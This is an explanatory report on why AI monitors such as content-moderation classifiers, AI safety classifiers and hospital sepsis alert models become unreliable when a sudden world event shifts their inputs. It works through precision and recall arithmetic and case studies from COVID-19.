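# Keeping AI monitors reliable when world events suddenly change their inputs

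## What AI monitors do and how a sudden event can break them

An AI monitor is a model that scores each item in a stream and flags those that look harmful or need review. The items may be social media posts, hospital records, requests to a chatbot, or the actions of another AI system. Developers use past examples both to build the monitor and to decide how high a score must be for an item to be flagged. Both steps rely on new items resembling the old ones. A pandemic, a war or a wave of cyberattacks can make new items very different within days. The monitor keeps producing scores, but it may now miss more harm or flag many harmless items, and the people who run it may not find out for weeks.

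A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it now receives. A shock is a distribution shift that a world event causes within hours to weeks.

### From a score to an action

Many monitors are safety classifiers, which sort inputs or outputs into safe and unsafe. In the traditional method, described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and the classifier learns from those labels to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is not given the policy text, so if the company rewrites the policy, the classifier keeps applying the old version until someone retrains it.

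The classifier gives each new item a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any item that scores above it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for comment-section software, gives a simple example. The software gets a toxicity score from Perspective, a Google service, and uses a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose draft scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second draft also scores above 0.8, the software holds it for a moderator to decide.

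Deciding what to do after a monitor flags something is a separate step. Meta (2022) describes using one model to predict whether a post is hate speech and a different system to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Most removals happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that hand requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Users can turn this off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, according to Anthropic's help pages. In hospitals, a flag usually alerts a nurse or doctor.

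Some operators run two monitors in sequence. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews what it picked. Because a false flag from the small classifier only uses some computing time, operators can tolerate an error rate that could be damaging in a classifier that deletes users' posts.

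A flag always concerns a single item. A drift alarm warns that the stream as a whole has changed, and it requires a separate mechanism.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 are scams. The prevalence, or share of harmful items, is 0.1%. If the platform's monitor catches 900 of the scams, its recall is 90% and its false negative rate, the share of harmful items it misses, is 10%. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless posts, its false positive rate is 1%, and it wrongly flags 9,990 posts a day.

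Precision is the share of flags that are right. The monitor raises 900 + 9,990 = 10,890 flags, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%. About eleven flags in twelve are wrong, even though the monitor misjudges only 1% of harmless posts. The cause is the low prevalence, as the general formula shows:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

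When prevalence is 0.1%, most flags are false positives, and raising the false positive rate by one percentage point nearly doubles the number of flags.

Harmful content can be even rarer in practice. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. It reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. When the researchers audited their human labels, they avoided plain accuracy because it can be arbitrarily high when almost everything is harmless. On the imagined platform, a monitor that flags nothing is right about 99.9% of posts, while the working monitor is right about 99.0%.

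Researchers often report one of two summary figures instead. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.15 here. It depends on prevalence because precision does. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends on neither prevalence nor the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models but less useful for judging a monitor in operation. If an event raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, even though the monitor would flag many more items.

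### What an event can change

Here, x is the content of a post and y is whether the post is harmful. If a severe earthquake strikes a country where the platform is popular, it can change the platform's data in three ways.

A sudden event can bring new kinds of input, which changes p(x), the mix of content. For example, thousands of people may appeal for money for their relatives, giving bank details and the names of villages and charities that never appeared in the training data. Most of the appeals are genuine. The probability that a post with given content is harmful, p(y|x), does not change, so a careful reviewer would judge each post just as before. Some researchers call this "virtual" drift because the correct boundary between the classes has not moved (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Learning under Concept Drift*). The monitor can still misjudge the new posts, because it learned only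 an approximation of that boundary and learned it from other posts. A monitor built on a language model is at a further disadvantage if the event happens after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

The earthquake can also change the prevalence of scams, p(y). Scammers may send three times as many messages using the same scripts as before, so what scams look like, p(x|y), stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that p(y|x) may still change. An ambiguous plea for help that was probably genuine when scams were rare is now less likely to be genuine, even though the rules have not changed.

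This kind of change has an exact correction. *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out how to adjust predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem once the new prevalence is known. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the adjustment is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

If prevalence rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the multiplier is about 3. A post that scored 0.60 had odds of 1.5; it now has odds of about 4.5, which is a probability of 0.82. If the threshold for flagging is 0.8, the post goes from unflagged to flagged. The correction works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 60% of posts that score 0.60 are harmful, and only if someone knows the new prevalence, which is hard to determine in the first days after a disaster.

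Finally, the event can change the standard for what counts as harmful. The platform might forbid all fundraising by unverified accounts for a month, so that a post it permitted on Monday is a violation on Tuesday. Here p(y|x) changes because people have redefined y. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of newspaper comment moderation that extends into the start of COVID-19, gives the examples of a new hate speech regulation and a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments. In its narrow sense, concept drift means only this kind of change. Lu and colleagues, like many others, use the term for any change in the joint distribution p(x, y), which makes the literature confusing.

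A real event usually combines these changes, but each affects a monitor's figures differently. Each row below therefore changes one thing about the ordinary day and keeps the total at 1,000,000 posts.

| Day | Harmful posts | Caught | False flags | All flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% | 90% | 0.15 |
| A tenth of harmless posts are unfamiliar | 1,000 | 900 | 18,981 | 19,881 | 4.5% | 90% | 0.09 |
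| Familiar scams triple | 3,000 | 2,700 | 9,970 | 12,670 | 21.3% | 90% | 0.34 |
| 500 extra scams of a new kind, all missed | 1,500 | 900 | 9,985 | 10,885 | 8.3% | 60% | 0.15 |
| A new rule forbids 5,000 posts that were harmless | 6,000 | 950 | 9,940 | 10,890 | 8.7% | 16% | 0.11 |

On the day with unfamiliar harmless posts, those posts make up a tenth of all harmless posts, or 99,900. The monitor flags 10% of them (9,990) and the usual 1% of the other 899,100 (8,991). With the 900 real scams it also flags, the total is about 19,900. Precision falls from 8.3% to 4.5%, although the monitor detects harm as well as it did before. Reviewers have about 9,000 more posts to read, none of which are scams.

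When familiar scams triple, precision and F1 both more than double, even though the monitor is the same and the number of scams that get through has risen from 100 to 300. Comparing F1 scores from before and after an event can therefore mislead if prevalence changed in between. With the new kind of scam, recall drops by a third, but the number of flags differs from the ordinary day's by only five, and F1 is the same to two decimal places. Under the new rule, if the monitor flags the newly forbidden posts at its usual 1%, the flags are identical to those of the ordinary day, because neither the posts nor their scores have changed.

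### Shocks and gradual drift

Most shifts happen more slowly than those caused by an earthquake. Lu and colleagues distinguish sudden change from incremental change, which passes through intermediate stages, and from gradual change, in which old and new patterns alternate for a while. They add a fourth type, in which an old pattern returns.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures slow drift in the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 did somewhat worse on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 who did not. That decline built up over most of a decade, which is ample time to collect labels and retrain. A shock of the same size can be harder to handle because it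 can do the damage in a week, before anyone has labelled any of the new data.

Models can also fail abruptly without a shock. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets of weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, all chosen because they contained no abrupt changes. Quality declined with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models stayed accurate for a long time, in one case a year, and then deteriorated sharply, while a different model on the same data stayed accurate. These models predict quantities rather than flag harm, so the result applies only loosely to monitors. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about blaming an event when a monitor gets worse just after it.

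### Why the failure is often silent

A monitor gives no error signal when its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Someone has to compare its decisions with true labels to notice the drop, and those labels typically do not arrive in real time (Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*). Periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found the same delay in four AI systems in routine clinical use. Their calibration drifted after deployment, and checks against patient outcomes lagged because the outcomes were recorded late. Missing inputs and late-arriving data were earlier warning signs. Evidence from systems in use is more valuable than a simulation, but these changes came from everyday shifts in hospital workflow, not a single event.

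Labels are scarce as well as late. On an ordinary day the imagined platform misses 100 scams in a million posts, so a reviewer would have to label 10,000 random posts, on average, to find one. Operators therefore choose which posts to label. Markov and colleagues combined a random sample with items that scored above a threshold and items that scored near 0.5, where their model was least certain. About 40% of the items they selected this way had some undesired label, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. The method is efficient in ordinary times, but two of its three sources depend on the model's scores. A new kind of scam that scored close to zero would reach a labeller only through the random sample.

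Counting flagged items doesn't show how much harm a monitor misses. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm which slips past a classifier is counted as passed traffic, so the number of blocked items doesn't change. The 500 missed scams in the table are an example.

An operator also cannot rely on the monitor's confidence, the probability that it assigns to its own verdict. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text. They then added noise to the embeddings without changing the classifier. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. This can happen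 because such a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then uses the sign of the sum for its verdict and the distance from zero for its confidence. Noise can push the sum to the wrong side of zero but leave it just as far from zero, so the verdict is wrong and the confidence stays high.

The noise in this experiment simulated an update to the underlying language model, not a world event. It may also have been larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues equate 0.02, the noise level at which the classifier collapsed, with a rotation of about one degree. But by their formula for random noise, 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates gives a total length of about 0.6, compared with an embedding length of 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a broken classifier can be confident than that small changes can break one. Statistical tests that compare whole distributions of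 scores can detect changes that an average hides, but a changed distribution does not necessarily mean more errors.

### Four responses

An operator's quickest response is to change the threshold, which needs no new training. After the earthquake, a higher threshold would spare many genuine appeals but let more scams through, and a lower one would do the reverse. Meta describes the same dilemma, with overly aggressive technology removing millions of legitimate posts and overly lenient technology failing to act on near-copies of posts already judged to be violations. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to be cautious and accepted that its classifiers, which trigger in under 5% of sessions, would sometimes catch harmless requests. Changing the threshold works best when prevalence has changed. It doesn't change how the monitor ranks posts, so if genuine appeals now score higher than the new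 scams, every threshold that catches the scams also catches the appeals.

An operator can also have the monitor abstain, or switch it off for a time. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a model that marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate and makes no prediction for them. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. On the imagined platform, abstaining would remove the 9,990 false flags on unfamiliar posts, but it would leave 99,900 posts without a verdict, plus whatever scams were among them.

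Updating the monitor is the direct way to handle new inputs and new rules. Developers usually retrain it on fresh labels, which again means waiting for them. Self-training avoids the wait by retraining a model on labels it assigned itself, but this can reinforce the model's mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu leave the classifier unchanged and retrain a small layer that corrects its verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the written policy as an input, so a developer can change the standard by editing the text. These models are slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

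The remaining option is to send more items to people. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, the 9,000 extra flags in the earthquake example would add 150 hours of work a day, enough for about 19 more full-time reviewers. Meta ranks its review queue so that people read the potentially most harmful content first. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move towards AI-led enforcement, partly to respond faster to real-world events, while keeping people for the most complex and high-impact decisions. Reviewers also supply the labels needed to update the monitor, so if they spend all their time clearing false flags, the platform will learn little about what its monitor is missing and will have to wait longer for a better one.

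## A newspaper's comment filter at the start of COVID-19

Most operators have human verdicts on only a few of the items their monitors score. A newspaper whose staff read every comment before deciding whether to publish it has a verdict and a date for each one, so researchers can measure how a monitor would have performed during a sudden event. Justen and colleagues did this with comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper from November 2018 to June 2020. They trained their classifiers on the archive afterwards, so the results are for hypothetical filters rather than one the newspaper relied on. The classifiers use word counts, an older method.

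### Two training sets, one set of test comments

The archive holds 256,173 comments, of which the newspaper's moderators rejected 16,850, or 6.6%. Justen and colleagues treat a rejected comment as abusive. They discarded accepted comments at random until the two classes were the same size overall. This common step stops a classifier from learning to accept everything, but it means their scores apply to a stream with far more abuse than the real one.

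Researchers usually test a classifier with a random split, setting aside a random part of the data for testing and training on the rest. Comments from the same week, or even the same argument, then end up in both parts, which gives the classifier an advantage it won't have with next month's comments. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that random splits consistently overestimated performance on new data across a range of language tasks. Researchers can avoid this with a time-ordered split, training on earlier items and testing on later ones. But the two tests use different items, so their scores may differ partly because one set is harder.

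Justen and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the test comments fixed and varying the training data. The test comments run from November 2019 to June 2020. The training set for the "older" model ends when that period begins, while the set for the "overlapping" model draws on all 20 months. Both training sets are the same size, and neither contains any of the test comments.

Over the whole test period, F1 was 0.590 for the older model and 0.632 for the overlapping one. The monthly figures vary much more:

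| Month | F1, older | F1, overlapping | Gap in F1 | Recall, older | Recall, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 | 0.622 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
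| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

The gap in F1 grew from 0.010 in January to 0.117 in March. January had the narrowest gap of the eight months, so this comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the pandemic explanation. A fairer comparison uses the average gap, which was 0.036 from November to February and 0.097 from March to June. The gap jumped in March and then stayed between 0.085 and 0.117, which looks more like the effect of a sudden event than of training data slowly ageing.

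### Words missing from the training data

Justen and colleagues think the likely cause is new vocabulary, and the way their classifiers represent text makes this plausible. They first removed very common words such as articles and reduced the others to a base form. They then turned each comment into a list of 3,000 numbers, one for each of the most frequent words and two-word phrases. In its basic form, the number for a word is:

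weight = uses in this comment × log(all comments / comments containing the word)

A word counts for more if a comment repeats it and for less if it is common across all comments. Software called Auto-sklearn then spent up to a day searching through 15 types of classifier and their settings, and combined the best into one model.

These numbers do not include any word outside the list of 3,000. If a reader writes that virologists are criminals, and "virologist" is not on the list, the classifier receives only "criminal". Adding the word to the list would not help by itself, because the classifier learns how much each word should count towards rejection from past decisions on comments that contain it. There are no such decisions for a word that never occurred in the training comments.

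The paper lists the most frequent words that first appeared during the test period. In November and December 2019, the top new word occurred 58 times. In January and February, the top new word was "Kemmerich", a politician's surname, which occurred 227 times, while "corona" occurred 123 times. In March and April, "corona" occurred 3,019 times, and the list also included the German words for virologist (316), mask requirement (229) and panic buying (149). Ordinary news also introduces new words, but none of the others was nearly as frequent as "corona".

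The timing and the word lists support the explanation but don't prove it. Newer language models can at least represent rare or new words. *Hatevolution* (2025) examines the separate question of how well 20 of these models cope with changing hate speech.

### Why F1 is lower than both precision and recall

For the older model in March, the paper reports a precision of 0.633, a recall of 0.603 and an F1 of 0.525. F1 for a single class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 0.618 here. The reported F1 is probably different because all three figures are averages over two classes. Software can calculate each figure once with "abusive" as the class to find and once with "acceptable", then average the two results. An F1 averaged this way need not lie between the average precision and the average recall. *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support*, a help page for scikit-learn,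 the library on which Auto-sklearn is built, notes this for averages weighted by class size.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the plain average of the class F1 scores never exceeds the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The difference can reach 0.5 and is large when most of a classifier's errors are in one direction. The older model's difference grew from 0.03 in January to 0.09 in March and 0.13 in June, so its errors became more one-sided.

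Justen and colleagues do not say how they averaged the scores for the two classes. If they gave both classes equal weight, the three monthly figures are enough to work out roughly how large each class was and how well the model did on it. On that assumption, the older model in March would have correctly classified about 89% of one class, which made up 38% of the test comments, and only 32% of the other. Its F1 scores for the two classes would be 0.59 and 0.46, which average to 0.525. The overlapping model's March figures also imply a class of 38%. Both models judged the same comments, so this agreement supports the assumption of equal weights.

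This calculation from the published F1 scores cannot show which class is which, because the averages would be the same if the two were swapped. Either the older model wrongly flagged about 68% of acceptable comments in March, which would have given moderators far too much to read, or it missed about 68% of abusive ones. A newspaper would need to respond to these two failures in opposite ways.

### How much of the drop was due to the pandemic

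The overlapping model's F1 also fell, from 0.693 in November to 0.572 in June, even though its training data included comments from those months. Only 32.7% of that data came from the test period, and Justen and colleagues suggest that the older comments hurt the model's performance.

A change in the mix of comments may explain more of this decline. By the same calculation, the class that the models handled better fell from about half of the test comments in January to 38% in March and 26% in June. The mix affects F1, as in the earthquake example, but not recall averaged equally over the classes, which for the overlapping model was 0.659 in January and 0.666 in June.

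The change in class mix also accounts for part of the older model's F1 drop, from 0.641 in January to 0.525 in March. If the model had kept its January accuracy on each class, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.61. The rest of the drop came from the model getting worse at classifying comments. Its average recall, for which guessing gives 0.5, fell from 0.655 to 0.603, so it lost a third of its advantage over guessing in two months. The overlapping model's average recall rose slightly over the same period. The pandemic effect therefore remains after correcting for the class mix, but it is smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

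The overlapping model is an imperfect stand-in for an up-to-date filter. A filter trained mainly on recent comments might have done better, in which case the gap understates how much old data hurts performance. On the other hand, the overlapping model could learn from comments posted in May and then classify comments posted in March, which no filter in use could do.

More seriously, the moderators may have changed their standards. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann et al., 2021) describes comments from the same months at the *Rheinische Post*, probably the same newspaper. Its moderators had reasons besides hate to reject comments, such as advertising or complaints about moderation, and they often knew which accounts to watch. Five paid members of the public also judged each of 85,000 comments. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914 when predicting what most of the five would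 reject, but only 0.791 for the moderators' decisions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the moderators' decisions depended partly on things that are hard to learn from the text.

The shift in the mix supports the same conclusion. Scaled up to the full stream of comments, it implies that the newspaper's rejection rate either fell from about 7% in January to between 2% and 3% in June, or rose to about 16%. Readers, moderators, or both may have changed their behavior. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the recent comments used to train the overlapping model contained the new words and reflected any new moderation standard. To separate them, researchers would need the same people to judge comments from before and after March 2020 under one fixed policy.

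### Forwards and backwards in time

In a second test, Justen and colleagues divided the archive into five blocks of four months and reduced each to 5,007 comments. They trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. Training on an earlier block and testing on a later one lowered F1 by up to 0.31, while the reverse lowered it little or not at all. They suggest that this is because later comments still mention old stories, so a classifier trained on them also learns much of the older vocabulary.

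The last block, March to June 2020, had some of the lowest scores. Its vocabulary also differed most from that of the other blocks in a comparison of word-importance rankings. But because this block comes last, any classifier trained on another block is tested on it forwards in time. If its comments were harder to classify for any reason, including the changed mix, forward tests would look worse than backward tests even without a memory effect.

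Over longer periods, models also do worse on text older than their training data. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested a hate speech model trained on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023. Its F1 was between 0.81 and 0.91 on other tweets from 2020 to 2022, but between 0.57 and 0.65 on tweets from 2013 to 2015. The scores fell partly because the early tweets were harder. Even a model trained on all ten years scored only 0.64 to 0.77 on them. Compared with that model, training only on the later years lowered F1 by 0.06 to 0.12.

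### Vaccine tweets in the same months

Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, studied classifiers that sort English tweets into positive, neutral and negative views of vaccines. These classifiers measure opinion rather than flag harm, but the study covers the same shock with different data and methods. The methods were fastText, a simple, fast text classifier, and BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

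The researchers divided 11,893 labelled tweets into 90-day periods. They trained each model on 1,600 tweets from the previous 360 days, tested it on every later period, and repeated the procedure 50 times with different samples. The paper's discussion reports a decline in performance of over 20% in three years, most of it within ten months, whereas Justen and colleagues later described a sudden drop of about 20% in early 2020.

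The measurements fit both descriptions. The first fastText model lost 5–10% of its initial F1, recovered fully by autumn 2019, and then fell to about 20% below its starting point in early 2020. Because the study used 90-day periods, it cannot show whether this last fall took a week or three months. The percentages are relative to the starting F1, which was only 0.42 for this model, so a 20% loss is about 0.08. The older newspaper model dropped 18% by the same measure from January to March, before any correction for the mix.

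BERT scored higher than fastText but lost a similar proportion of its score, so the problem was not limited to simple classifiers. As with the newspaper, the task also seems to have become harder. Newly trained models also did worse from January 2020, and agreement between the human labellers fell from a kappa of almost 0.45 to 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the drop in the models' scores came from negative tweets, the smallest of the three classes.

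Müller and Salathé also compared a fastText model trained in August 2018 with models retrained every 90 days. They averaged each week's predictions into an index of opinion of vaccines, from −1 (all negative) to 1 (all positive). The retrained models' index turned downwards in mid-2019 and fell further in 2020. The old fastText model's index stayed flat and ended 0.3 points higher. A health agency relying on it would have seen a plausible, steady line while opinion was getting worse. The old BERT model made a similar but smaller error.

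Cheatham, Kummervold and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the vaccine stance of Italian tweets and addressing language changes*, found a comparable drop with a larger language model. Their classifier was 72.8% accurate on tweets from the period of its training data, November 2019 to June 2020, but 62.1% on tweets from April to September 2021, after the vaccine roll-out. Adding newer tweets to the training data raised accuracy on the later period to 71.3%. But the later test set was a fifth of 435 tweets, or 87, so the improvement is eight more tweets classified correctly.

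### Time-ordered tests elsewhere

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random and time-ordered splits on five datasets in four languages. The drop in F1 from the random to the time-ordered split mostly grew with the period a dataset covered. With models related to BERT, it was less than 0.01 on English tweets from a single ten-day period, 0.10 on Italian tweets from 26 months, and 0.13 to 0.17 on English tweets from 33 months. The exception was a Chinese dataset about sexism, where F1 fell by less than 0.01 over eight years, perhaps because its creators had searched for general terms such as "feminism" instead of current events.

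The 33-month dataset also contains a small shock, since much of the abuse in its later part concerns contestants on an Australian cooking show, a topic almost absent from the earlier part. With the time-ordered split, the best model's recall for abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%, while its precision rose from 83% to 88%. A moderator checking only the flagged tweets would have thought the model was working well. The later tweets do not seem to have been inherently harder to classify, because a general language model that Jin and colleagues had not trained on this task did better on them than on the random test set.

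Jin and colleagues also repeated the comparison after removing topic-related words, mostly names and hashtags from the show. The gap between the two splits shrank from 0.129 to 0.099. If the newspaper's filter behaved similarly, unfamiliar words would explain part of its loss but not most of it.

Outside abuse detection, the results are mixed. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that random splits inflated the accuracy of network traffic classifiers by at least 3.5%. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), which classifies newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty, found almost no difference between random and chronological splits. One of its models had an F1 of 0.771 on articles from 2006–2012 after training on earlier text, and 0.767 with a random split. Those test years include the 2008 financial crisis, so a major event does not always make a classifier worse. The collection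 goes back to 1900, and articles about earlier crises may have given the model much of the language it needed. By contrast, the newspaper's older model was trained on only a year of comments, none of which mentioned a coronavirus.

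## Hospital sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the patient record software company Epic Systems, to find patients who are developing sepsis. Unlike the filters that Justen and colleagues tested, which no newspaper was using, the model was already running when COVID-19 arrived, and nurses had to deal with its alerts.

### From a patient's record to a nurse

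The original version of the model is a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan's committee on clinical AI, explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score represents the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan alerts staff at a score of 6 or more and that Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8. Thresholds this low produce many false alarms by design. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients who scored exactly 6 would not develop sepsis within six hours.

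Each hospital decides who sees an alert. *Alert to Action* (2023) describes how Ochsner, a US health system, sorts patients into four risk groups and interrupts staff only for the top two. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes two emergency departments in San Diego that run a different sepsis model inside Epic's software. The alerts there go to nurses, because they open patients' charts so often, and the nurses decide whether to call a doctor.

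The Epic model performed poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, but the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63.

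### Fewer patients, more alerts

For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, researchers from four health systems collected the model's scores from November 2019 to late April 2020. They aligned the data to each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They used the same threshold for every hospital, so their counts may differ from the number of alerts staff saw at hospitals with other settings.

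The last column below shows how many alerts there would have been if the share of patients with an alert had stayed at its level of three weeks before the first case.

| Week starting, in days from first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Alerts at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 953 |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% | 956 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 922 |
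| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 806 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 644 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 622 |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 607 |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 613 |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. At the old rate, 6,634 patients would have produced about 620 alerts, but they produced 1,363, or 2.2 times as many. Alerts then kept rising for another two weeks. The share of patients with alerts generally increased at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

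### Why the alerts increased

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery to make room for COVID-19 patients, and people who come in for planned operations are usually less ill than other patients. Removing them raises the share of patients with alerts even if nothing else changes. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts as before, a share of 14%. Cancelled surgery can therefore explain less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%, and none of the 410 additional alerts. The timing also suggests another cause. Between the weeks starting on days 14 and 21, the number of patients fell by only 3%, but alerts rose by 31%.

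The additional alerts probably came from patients with COVID-19. More than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since a severe viral infection can lead to sepsis. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

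More cases of sepsis would not have been enough to double the alerts if the model had kept alerting at its usual rates. At Michigan before the pandemic, it alerted on 33% of stays with sepsis, 17% of stays without it and 18% overall. At those rates, even if every patient had developed sepsis, the overall share would have risen only from 18% to 33%, a factor of 1.8. The increase at the 24 hospitals was a factor of 2.2. This comparison is rough because it applies one hospital's per-stay figures to daily counts from many hospitals, but it suggests that scores rose among patients with sepsis, patients without it, or both.

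The remaining explanation is that the model became less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls Michigan's alerts "spurious" and attributes them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now be caused by a virus absent from the model's training data. The letter gives no error rates. Singh co-wrote both the letter and the later 24-hospital study, which treats a loss of accuracy only as a possibility. That study did not measure accuracy, so it is evidence that the alert burden grew, but not that the model was failing.

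Later evidence suggests that the model ranked patients about as well as before. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of nine hospitals in which it separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. False alerts could still have increased, because a measure of ranking would not show them. COVID-19 most likely raised scores among patients both with and without sepsis, which would have increased the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the nine-hospital study, which covered January 2020 to June 2022, also found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

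*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found no surge in alerts and no significant change in AUROC during the pandemic, although the calibration of the sepsis models shifted. The study trained models on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records up to 2021. It used a separate model for each hospital, which may have helped. It also compared whole years, and a yearly average can hide a spike that lasts a few weeks.

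### The pause at Michigan and its cost

Nurses at Michigan noticed the problem before anyone had measured it. Singh recalls that they reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". The university's committee on clinical AI switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first case, then reached 15% in the week starting on day 14. A drift alarm based on this share would have needed no labels and could have gone off up to a week before the committee acted, though Michigan's own figures may have been different.

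The harm from pausing alerts depends on how many patients benefit from them. In the pre-pandemic Michigan data, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about four a week, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. A pause puts such patients at risk, although an alert would not necessarily have led to faster treatment for all of them.

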